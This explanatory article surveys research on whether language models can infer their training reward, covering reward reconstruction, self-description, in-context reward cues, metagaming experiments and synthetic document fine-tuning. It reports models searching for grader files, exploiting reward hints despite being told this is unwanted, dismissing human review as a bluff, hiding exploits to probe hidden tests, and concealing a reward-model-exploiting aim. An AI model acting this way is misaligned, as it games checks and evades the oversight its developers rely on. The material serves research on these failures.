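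The rank correlation between reconstructed and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. (Beigi and colleagues' introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but their results table shows it as the maximum.) The two rewards agreed on which answer was better in 84% to 88% of pairs. A judge model preferred new policies trained on the reconstructed rewards to the original policies in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the two were hard to tell apart.

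A reconstructed reward can also reproduce the grader's faults. Beigi and colleagues split the reconstructed reward into separate features and looked for those that inflated the scores of bad answers. For a reward biased towards length, they found 22 such features, which fell into four groups: long-winded elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding. To find them, they needed answers they already knew exploited the reward.

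These correlations probably overstate how much the scoring network learned about each particular grader. Reward models built from human judgements are likely to agree about many answers, so the network could partly match a grader's scores by learning what people generally like. All five graders also gave scores on a scale. A test suite that returns only pass or fail gives the observer less to recover, and these experiments don't show how well the method would work on one.

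### Why a language model is a poor reward model

An observer can use the policy itself as a reward model by computing $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each answer. Rafailov and colleagues used this in their training method, which adjusts a policy until its log-ratios fit human choices between pairs of answers. Only the difference in reward between the two answers matters in these choices, so the term that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

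These *implicit* reward models tend to judge new answers less accurately than *explicit* ones, which have an added network output that predicts a score directly. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) investigates the cause by training both kinds from the same six language models on the same data. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on answers that had been paraphrased or translated into another language. They did as well or better on mathematics and programming tasks, which differed from the training data in subject.

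Razin and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that an implicit reward model has the harder job because the same probabilities must both judge good answers and produce them. They proved that the policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 0.5 and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 148. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy could rank answers perfectly and still fail millions of times for each correct answer it produces.

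They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it never generated a valid route. A policy's probabilities can therefore contain accurate information about what scores well, even when its behaviour doesn't show it.

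Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to the implicit model's dependence on specific tokens. An explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which is often similar for two answers with the same meaning, whereas an implicit model's score is a sum over the answer's tokens. Raising the implicit score of one answer may therefore leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. Razin and colleagues studied models trained on pairs of answers, but a policy gradient also raises and lowers the probabilities of particular token sequences. The same weakness may well affect policies trained with a reward.

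### What the model has to work with

All these methods compare a trained model with an earlier one, but the trained model has no access to the earlier one when it runs. It computes only its own probabilities (the posterior, in Bayesian terms) and not the earlier model's (the prior). An answer with probability 0.4 could therefore have risen from 0.2 or fallen from 0.8. Some training methods store the changes separately from the original weights, but the network still computes with the sum of the two.

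A model might nonetheless be able to describe its current behaviour, which would be a first step towards guessing what training rewarded. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reported that models could describe behaviours they had learned during fine-tuning, although the training data demonstrated those behaviours without describing them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure programs that could then state "The code I write is insecure".

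Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley and colleagues' experiments to find how small a change to the weights would be enough to produce behavioral self-awareness. One model learned to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a certain word. The researchers then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety.

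Bozoukov and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible LoRA update, attached to a single layer was enough for a model to describe its own behaviour. With it, 100% of the gambling model's answers and 85% of the coding model's were correct, compared with 100% and 82% for much larger adapters covering every layer. In the conversation game, the small adapter did somewhat worse, with 66% and 56% for two target words, against 72% and 68% for the larger adapters. Replacing the small adapter with a single fixed vector, added to the network's internal activity, gave similar results.

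A fixed vector gives the model little opportunity to examine its own weights. A simpler explanation is that training strengthened a concept such as "risky", which then affected both the gambles the model chose and the word it used for itself. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and swapping one for the other gave correct self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time, so the models had not acquired a general ability to inspect themselves. Strengthening one concept is a small change, and the few bits that a reward supplies are easily enough to specify it.

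A model's self-description can also change when further training changes its behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that made them broadly harmful and then on data that reversed the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage and less so after the second.

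### Five banned ingredients

The models in these experiments learned from examples, not from a reward. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, used both methods to train Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. For the supervised version, a script replaced the banned ingredients in the model's own recipes with fixed substitutes, such as olive oil for butter, and the model learned to reproduce the results from prompts that never mentioned a ban. For the GRPO version, the model wrote eight recipes for each dish, and the reward for each recipe was the fraction of the five ingredients it left out, so a recipe with two of them scored 0.6.

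Agarwal then asked each model four kinds of question about 100 new dishes. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

| Question | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you use? (lists with none of the five) | 4.0% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| What would a chef use? (lists with at least one of the five) | 93.0% | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| What would a chef use that you would avoid? (banned ingredients named, out of five) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
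| You were trained to avoid certain ingredients; which? (answers naming at least one) | 65.0% | 19.0% | 18.7% |

Both methods taught the behaviour, and both made the model worse at describing it. GRPO reduced this ability more than supervised training did on two of the three measures. Agarwal had expected the opposite, reasoning that a model that has to infer the cause of its reward might form a clearer idea of the rule. GRPO's reward penalised five words and ignored everything else, so the model learned to avoid those words even when describing what a chef would use. The supervised model also learned to reproduce complete recipes, which may have preserved some of its knowledge of ordinary cooking.

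Agarwal acknowledges that the reporting test has a built-in difficulty. To name butter as something it avoids, the model has to write "butter", a word that training has made less likely. A low score may therefore reflect this suppression more than a lack of knowledge.

Agarwal tried two remedies. The first rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients when the question was about the model and for including them when it was about a chef. The two goals conflicted throughout training, and the model ended up using the banned ingredients almost everywhere, leaving only 3% of its own lists free of them. The second remedy added 20 supervised examples in which the model named all five ingredients it avoided. The number it named when asked stayed at 0.16, but its score on the question that told it about its training rose from 19% to 43%.

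In a further test, the model's statements about which ingredients it would use matched the recipes it then wrote 87.8% of the time. Guessing only from how often each ingredient appeared would have been right 77.4% of the time. Agarwal concludes that the model had access to the constraint and failed only when asked to list it.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the 87.8% doesn't seem to describe the models in the table. In the data for this test, only 19% of recipes left out garlic. Yet on a prompt like those used in training, the supervised and GRPO models left out all five ingredients, including garlic, in 94% and 96% of recipes. The figure may come from a different model or prompt. Also, some correct predictions don't require knowledge of the ban, since a model that knows the cuisine can predict that it won't put soy sauce in a Scandinavian salmon dish. And when asked what it would use,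 a model may start doing the task, so a consistent answer doesn't require separate knowledge of its own habits.

The experiment covers one small model, five ingredients and one wording for each question. The two training methods also used different amounts of data, with the supervised model training on 900 dishes three times each and the GRPO model on 300 dishes once. The experiment shows that a model can follow a rule it learned from a reward without being able to state it. Testing whether rewards generally weaken self-description more than examples do would require many more models and tasks.

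### Self-description without self-knowledge

A correct self-description may also come from general knowledge about AI systems. To test for this, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked nine models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. The evaluations covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, exploiting flawed tests and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They ran three of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

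When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of just 0.04 with their measured behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the model's own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves worked even better, with a correlation of 0.35. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, as models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

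These results are compatible with Betley and colleagues' findings. Fine-tuning a model only on risky choices pushes its behaviour strongly in one direction, and a single word can describe the change. Blandfort and Pawar asked ordinary models how often they do something and how that rate varies between situations, which is harder because no single answer contains the rate. The models also had no training in reporting it. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the new predictions partly described the old model.

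Training a separate adapter to draw out self-descriptions works better. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) introduced an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled this up by giving hundreds of copies of one model different known behaviours, then training a single adapter that made each copy state its own. When attached to new copies, the adapter helped an investigating program identify 59% of hidden behaviours, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

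Every copy started from the same model, so the adapter could learn what that model was like and supply some of the comparison with it that a trained model lacks. One of Shenoy and colleagues' experiments supports this. When they added a behaviour after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22% to 26% of answers, compared with 8% to 10% when the behaviour was already in the shared starting model. The figure was zero without the adapter, so the comparison with a starting model seems to help but is not essential.

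### Reporting a behaviour and reporting its cause

A perfect description of a model's behaviour would still leave out the reward that produced it. In the recipe experiment, "I don't cook with butter" would be true of both trained models, but "A script scored my recipes by counting five ingredients" would be true only of the GRPO model, since the supervised model never had a reward. Many different rewards could also have produced the same recipes, as in the coin game, where two different rewards fit the same behaviour.

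Shenoy and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model can report the cause. They attached their adapter to a model that other researchers had built to exploit known biases of reward models. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents about the biases and examples of the behaviour, then trained it further to keep its aim secret. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 biased behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It never stated that it was trying to score well with a reward model, the aim that connected all 52. This is weak evidence about ordinary policies, because this model had learned to hide its aim and had never had policy-gradient training. The adapter had also been trained on copies with separate behaviours, which did not train it to find a common purpose behind several.

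To infer its reward from its behaviour, a model would have to apply a version of inverse reinforcement learning to itself. It would have to notice that it never uses butter, recall that companies train models with rewards, and conclude that some grader probably penalised butter. It could recall how companies train models only if it had read about it, and the conclusion would be false for the supervised model in Agarwal's experiment.

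## Signs of the reward that a model sees during a task

The reward itself isn't in the model's context, but many tasks put information there that correlates with it. For example, a model that runs its program and reads that two tests failed has good evidence that its reward will be low if it stops there. Such evidence is a *reward cue*. It appears before the episode ends, so the model can still change its answer.

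### Cues in current tasks

| Reward cue | How it enters the context | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The model runs tests that came with the task | The grader may use other, hidden tests |
| Error messages | A compiler or tool rejects what the model wrote | Code that runs can still be wrong |
| A user's approval | The user replies partway through a conversation | Users can be happy with a wrong answer |
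| A stated scoring rule | The prompt describes what earns points | The description may be incomplete or false |
| Scores between attempts | Software returns a number and the model tries again | The final reward may use a different formula |

Training on single answers, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, provides none of these signs. In multi-turn training, the model alternates between writing and using tools, and it often sees test results and error messages. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses programming tasks partly because they often contain clear cues about what the grader checks, such as whether the tests pass.

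Training tasks now extend beyond programming. The research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build training tasks. They described rapid growth in office work, such as filing reports, editing spreadsheets and navigating the sales software Salesforce. In these tasks the software's responses can act as cues, since a model probably won't earn any reward if a form doesn't save.

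Explicit scores are easiest to find in evaluations and in systems that search for a good solution without changing the language model's weights. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reproduced a task from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The agent has to make a training program run faster, and it can use a "score action" to score its current submission. According to the prompt, only its best valid score counts. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), an agent writes reward functions for training other programs on control tasks. The agent can read a history file that lists each earlier attempt and its reward.

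A model with tools can also find cues that nobody meant to provide. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on tasks designed to bring out attention to the grader. The checkpoints searched for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts. In one example, which the researchers say they hand-picked, the model found a file called `grader.py` in its workspace and added an irrelevant piece of text-processing code because the file checked for it. The researchers also describe METR's evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite, in effect creating its own cue.

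### Two networks and a slot machine

The *two-armed bandit*, a standard toy problem, shows how much difference it makes for a network to read evidence about its reward. The bandit is a slot machine with two levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. The writer Gwern, who credits the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick with the example, uses it to dispute Turner's claim that trained agents do not aim at reward. He compares two networks trained by the same policy-gradient algorithm.

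The simpler network has no input. It can be as small as a single number $\theta$, which sets the probability of choosing left to $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Choosing left gives a reward of 1 and choosing right gives 0, so training raises $p$ from 50% to, say, 99%. If the rewards are then swapped and training has stopped, the network still chooses left 99% of the time and gets a reward on only 1% of pulls on average.

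Resuming the training helps only slowly. Under REINFORCE without a baseline, each pull of the left arm now earns 0 and therefore changes nothing. Only the rare pulls of the right arm move $\theta$, so the average change per pull is

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,p(1-p),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With $p=0.99$ and $\eta=0.1$, that is about −0.001. The network needs roughly 1,100 pulls to return to 50%, as many as it took to learn the habit in the first place.

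Gwern's other network is recurrent and receives the history of its rewards at each step. If the payoffs swap from time to time during training, it can learn to adapt. Once training ends and its weights are fixed, it fails only a few times after a swap, perhaps five, before it abruptly starts choosing the other arm.

A short calculation shows where a number like five could come from. Suppose the good arm pays 75% of the time and the bad arm 25%, and that there was a 1% chance of a swap just before the current run of pulls. A failure is then three times as likely if the chosen arm has become the bad one. After $n$ failures in a row, the odds that a swap has happened are

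$$\frac{P(\text{swap})}{P(\text{no swap})}=\frac{1}{99}\times 3^n.$$

Four failures give odds of 81 to 99, so staying is still slightly better. Five give odds of 243 to 99, a probability of 71%, so the network should switch. If further swaps could happen during the run, it should switch a little sooner. If the good arm always gave a reward, one failure would be enough. Training strengthens whatever internal computation turns past results into good choices, and the best such computation makes the same choices as this formula, even if the network doesn't contain the formula itself.

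With fixed weights, the no-input network can only ever compute one pair of probabilities, $\pi_\theta(a)$. The recurrent network computes

$$\pi_\theta(a_t\mid a_1,r_1,\dots,a_{t-1},r_{t-1}),$$

which can change whenever the record of rewards changes. No amount of evidence about the reward can affect the no-input network's choice unless something edits its weights.

But the recurrent network learns to use its past rewards only if they help predict which arm will give a reward next. If the left arm had given the reward throughout training, the network could have ignored its past rewards without getting less reward, and it might have learned "left" as rigidly as the simpler network did.

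Responding to rewards also doesn't require much understanding of them. Gwern points out that once the recurrent network has solved the problem, a simple rule could replace it by adding up recent rewards and switching when the total is low. Such a rule uses evidence about the reward, but saying that it holds a belief about the reward would be an overstatement. He also speculates that a large network without the input, trained through enough swaps, could come to use its changing weights as the record of past rewards.

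### Learning to learn from rewards

Researchers call this arrangement *meta-reinforcement learning*. A slow algorithm adjusts the weights, and the resulting network runs a faster learning process in its memory. Two papers introduced the modern version in 2016. In *RL²*, Duan and colleagues gave a recurrent network its last reward as an input. The other paper was *Learning to reinforcement learn*, by Wang, Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind.

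One of Wang and colleagues' experiments used a bandit with eleven arms. Only one of the first ten arms was good, and the eleventh gave a very small reward whose size identified the good arm. The trained network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then go straight to the good one. It gave up some immediate reward to find out which arm was good, much as GPT-5.6 Sol used its submissions to find out about hidden tests.

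Language models have a different architecture, but they too can base each output on everything earlier in their context. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, studied how such a network could improve its choices from past attempts and their rewards without any change to its weights. They began with an algorithm for bandits. In its simplest form, the algorithm gives arm $k$ the following score after $t$ pulls:

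$$s_k=\frac{c}{t}\,\big(G_k-\lambda N_k\big).$$

Here $G_k$ is the total reward from that arm, $N_k$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it, and $c$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Arms with higher scores get higher probabilities, apart from a small share of random choices. An arm's score is positive only if its average reward exceeds $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ works much like the baseline in a policy gradient.

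Yu and colleagues prove that a network with a single layer of simplified attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier text, can carry out this algorithm exactly. The network must train on enough records of the algorithm at work and receive the rewards in its input. The proof shows that attention can learn from rewards in context, but not that ordinary language models learn to do so, because this network was trained to imitate an algorithm built for the purpose.

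They also tried a practical version on mathematics problems with real language models. The model scores its own answers by majority vote, adds a selected answer and its score to the context, and tries again. This substantially improved on the untouched models. Because the model produces the scores itself, they contain no information about an outside grader. Some of the improvement may also come from having a popular answer in the context, regardless of the score next to it.

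### Single answers and long tasks

In single-answer training, a language model reads the question and can answer different questions differently, but like the no-input network, it reads nothing that depends on how the grader will score its answer. If DeepSeek had replaced its answer key with a wrong one after training, the finished model would have answered exactly as before. *Physics of RL* describes the extreme case, a model that has memorised a look-up table of good actions for every training task and has no concept of reward.

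In a long agent task, a language model is closer to the recurrent network. It writes a program, reads that a test failed and rewrites the program, all with the same weights. Different test results would have led to a different program.

Such a cue can give a model more information about how its work would score than the reward later gives the weights. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct by the grader's hidden tests, and the visible tests pass 95% of the correct programs and 20% of the incorrect ones. A pass raises the probability that a program is correct from 50% to 83%, and a failure lowers it to 6%. On average, one run of the visible tests provides about 0.48 bits about the hidden result. The reward provides at most one bit for the whole episode, and only to the weights, so a model that tests several drafts can receive more than that during the task.

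The comparison with the recurrent network is still imperfect, because that network received the actual reward as input. A language model sees the visible test results during the episode but not the hidden ones. Training then strengthens whatever responses to the visible results have tended to score well, which may include writing special cases for the visible tests.

The language model's context also usually resets with each episode, whereas the memory in *RL²* lasted across several. Anything the model worked out about a particular grader is lost from its context unless software saves it, as *Beyond Scripted Search* does with a history file.

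### A hint that contradicts the instruction

Cues and instructions usually agree, so a model that follows a cue may just be trying to do the task. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, built a small experiment in which the two conflict.

The experiment grew out of a study on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. They examined a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve its capabilities. Over this stretch of training, the model reasoned about reward and searched for a grader more often. Successful cheating on the training tasks remained very rare.

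The model often recognised a test of its alignment and still chose the misaligned action. Its reasoning seemed to centre on the grader, although Schoen and colleagues had first thought that it was trying to work out whether a scenario was real. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, they therefore designed a task with no story that the model could doubt. The model has to output a number. The prompt contains an instruction and, separately, a conflicting hint that odd numbers earn reward. The *gaming rate* is how often the model gives an odd number.

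Schoen and colleagues compared an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the gaming rate, but the late checkpoint's rate was consistently higher than the other two across paraphrases.

The model might follow a hint in such a short prompt just because it is conspicuous. To check, Schoen and colleagues changed the name of the field. The model exploited the hint more and more during training when the field was called "score" or "grade", but did not exploit it when the field was called "cost" or "loss". If the model had followed the formula only because it stood out, it would have given odd numbers under every name, so it must have been responding to what the words mean.

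In one version, Schoen and colleagues wrote the hint as a program in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard language to read. The program prints the rule "reward = value % 2", which gives 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. The late checkpoint decoded the program by reasoning alone and then exploited the rule.

Confusion about what the user wanted doesn't explain the late checkpoint's behaviour well either. It sometimes gave odd numbers even when told that exploiting the hint would be misaligned and unwanted. Adding to the prompt that a certain percentage of responses "must be checked" reduced the gaming somewhat, but didn't eliminate it even when checking was almost certain. In another version, the checkpoint was told that a human would review the reasoning behind any violation, and it sometimes convinced itself that this was a bluff.

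The released o3's lower rate could mean that later safety training weakened the tendency, or that o3 had become better at spotting tests. In a comment below the post, one researcher bets that o3 relies heavily on recognising tests in this environment, since tests often come up in its reasoning, but adds that they hadn't yet run the experiment to check this.

Højmark and colleagues used a similar task in which the roles of odd and even numbers were sometimes reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the same research, describes one transcript in which the user asks for a random odd number. The prompt also contains metadata, apparently left in by accident, about a grader that rewards even numbers. The late checkpoint reasons that it should output an even number and returns 4. Højmark and colleagues label the transcript as cherry-picked,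 so it shows only that this can happen. Together with the toy environment, where the hint favoured odd numbers, it makes a simple preference for odd or even numbers an unlikely explanation.

Across the researchers' whole set of tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints explicitly reasoned about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Another language model judged each transcript, a method the researchers describe as noisy. Neither rate clearly rose from the early checkpoint to the late one.

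### The same cue read in different ways

A model can learn about its reward from a cue only if it already treats the cue as relevant to the reward. In the odd-number task, the metadata block described a fictitious grader, and the model drew a false conclusion about its reward because it took the block seriously. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model could make the opposite kind of mistake. It could correctly recognise a test in which it should refuse a dangerous instruction, yet wrongly conclude that obeying instructions earns the reward.

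In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues showed how easily the interpretation of a cue can change. They told models in the prompt that a grader preferred one programming style, such as double quotation marks, and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They then swapped the preferences and measured how far the model's style moved with the grader's preference. This gap is positive when the model followed the grader's preference.

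With the preferences in the user's message, the later model GPT-5.5 had gaps of +19 and +40 percentage points against the two rivals. After the researchers added a one-line prefix meant to prompt metagaming, the gaps became −9 and −5. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 considered whether the stated preference was a "trap" to see if it would choose the grader over OpenAI. A model that reasons this way may go against the stated grader to score well with a different one that it takes to be the real grader. Its behaviour would then wrongly look like indifference to reward.

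Both o3 checkpoints sided with the grader wherever the researchers put the preferences, but the placement affected which checkpoint did so more. Against users, the gap rose from +56 for the early checkpoint to +69 for the late one when the preferences were in the user's message. When they were in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger gap. On five other tests that put cues in the prompt, including the odd-and-even task, each checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which may have made it less responsive to anything in the prompt. The rise in Schoen and colleagues' toy environment is therefore poor evidence for a rise on every task that contains a cue. Because of these problems, Højmark and colleagues instead changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents.

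The recurrent network in the bandit problem learned during training that its reward input predicted which arm would give a reward. A language model could similarly learn that words like "grader" and "score" matter, from tasks in which attending to them led to higher reward. But it has already read a lot about grades, scores and costs before reinforcement learning begins. The gap between the early and late checkpoints in the toy environment suggests that reinforcement learning made the model act on such words more often. The model had probably learned from text what the words mean, including that a reward is something to raise and a cost something to lower.

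## How text about training gives a model beliefs about its reward

Papers, textbooks, code and news articles describe how companies score their models. Much of this text is used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. A model can therefore have beliefs about graders before any grader has scored its answers.

Text about training avoids two of the limits on the information weight updates can carry. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, and only about an answer the policy gave. A sentence can describe a grader flaw that the policy would never have found by chance, or say how many points a correct answer earns, which GRPO's standardisation hides. But the sentence describes graders in general or a grader used elsewhere, so the model has to connect it to its own training.

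### From a document to the present episode

Suppose a model has read that graders of programming tasks often run only a few tests. It must take several steps to get from this to a belief about its own reward, and it can fail at any of them.

| What the model has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Store the claim in a form it can use | It can recite the claim but doesn't act on it |
| Recognise that the claim is about models like itself | It treats the claim as a fact about other systems |
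| Recognise that a grader may score this episode | It mistakes ordinary use for training, or the reverse |
| Work out what this grader rewards | The text was wrong, or this grader is unusual |

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) group most of these steps under the name *situational awareness*. By their definition, a situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers train and test models like it, can recognise which stage it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. They illustrate the last condition with a story in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

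Some evidence suggests that models apply what they have learned to a particular character and not to AI systems in general. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Safety training had shaped how the model behaved as Claude, but under other names it seems to have relied instead on what it had read about AIs.

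### Pangolins and unnamed cities

A model does *out-of-context reasoning* when it uses facts from its training documents that do not appear in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. According to one description, a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The test prompt named Pangolin and asked an ordinary question in English, and a model passed if it replied in German.

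After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, performed the right task at most 6% of the time, against 2% before training. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. The best score fell to 9% when the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, which required the model to combine two documents. Even small models learned to recite the descriptions, but acting on them was harder and improved with model size.

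Another of their experiments added a reward. They trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, by PPO to write film reviews, with

$$R(y)=\text{sentiment}(y)+10\cdot\text{is\_german}(y).$$

The first term runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review $y$ is. The second adds ten points if the review is in German. The prompt was in English and mentioned Pangolin but not German. Models previously trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and reached an average reward of 9.16. Control models, trained on the same data without those descriptions, never learned to get the bonus and levelled off at 0.94.

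No document had linked German to reward. The descriptions only led the model to try German occasionally, and the reward then reinforced those answers. Text can therefore change what a policy learns from its reward by changing which answers it tries. After this training, the models tended to answer in German for other chatbots too, so the habit no longer depended on the original description.

A model can also infer a fact that none of its training documents contains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict the distances between five places, identified only by labels such as "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model inferred that City 50337 was Paris, and could answer questions about which country it was in and what people ate there with accuracy well above a chance baseline. In a similar test, models trained on the results of single coin flips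 could state whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

These models learned to predict the distances and coin flips themselves, but a policy gradient gives the policy no reward to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that a policy could piece together its grader from thousands of rewards in the same way. It applies more directly to published scores and descriptions of graders than to the rewards of the training run.

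### Making a model believe something

Researchers turned these demonstrations into a method called *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which they give a model a chosen belief, often a false one, and then see what the model does. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) describes the procedure, using the example of a model that comes to believe cakes bake best at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

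The researchers begin by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the claim they want to implant is true, including background and consequences. A language model then proposes kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, comes up with specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them. The researchers put a short marker before each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the trained model brings up the claim in unrelated conversations. Finally, they train the target model to predict the text, as in pretraining. In most experiments, they used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages to implant one claim in Llama 3.3 70B.

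Slocum and colleagues judged the results by *belief depth*, their term for three things: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim under challenge, and whether its internal activity resembles its activity for things it knows. In the cake example, a related task might be writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The challenges included a debate with another model, and a warning that the model had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense.

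Plausible claims did well on all three measures. The models applied them several logical steps away from the original subject and usually defended them in debate. Letting a reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. A model that only read a claim in its prompt often used it in tasks but gave it up under pressure. Højmark and colleagues implanted beliefs about graders through documents partly because they expected a model to disbelieve many of the same claims if it read them in a prompt.

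Implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge were brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. In a strict test, Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements using the model's internal activity. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events. A claim about a new grader is similar to those they missed, since the model has read little that could contradict it. Beliefs about graders may therefore be among the easier beliefs to implant, unless the preference attributed to the grader is bizarre.

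It is less clear why documents work better than conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on facts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The models recalled these facts better after training on documents than after training on the same content as questions and answers. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning from documents, whereas a conversation about unfamiliar facts may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

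Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that models trained on documents about a single false claim lost, as a side effect, much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. To avoid training a new model for each claim, they trained one model on documents about thousands of claims, each document preceded by its claim in a special field of the prompt. They then put new false claims in that field. After training on 10,000 claims, the model acted on the new claims without mentioning their source in 86% of simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. These beliefs held up less well when challenged than beliefs produced by training a separate model on documents about each claim.

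Sutradhar and Roger count a model as believing a claim if it behaves as though it does. They also used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the field, and they acknowledge that training directly on what their behavioural tests measure makes those tests harder to trust. The same caution applies to beliefs about reward, because a model can learn to act on a claim, or to avoid mentioning its source, without the claim becoming part of its general knowledge.

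### Biases the model was never rewarded for

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for film recommendations at the end of an answer. Further training rewarded the model for satisfying most of these biases but left a few out. The model satisfied the omitted ones as well. It must have learned about them from the documents, since it had never been rewarded for them.

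In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains on pairs of answers. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, scored them by how many applicable biases they satisfied, and paired the two highest-scoring with the two lowest. They removed all data involving five of the biases, but the training still made the model exploit those five more often, along with the ones it had trained on. Training the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers generalised less well.

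Preference training couldn't have taught the model what the five missing biases were, but it could strengthen a general tendency to do whatever reward models are supposed to like. The model had already learned the details from the documents. This fits the idea that a reward, which carries little information, selects a concept the model has learned from text.

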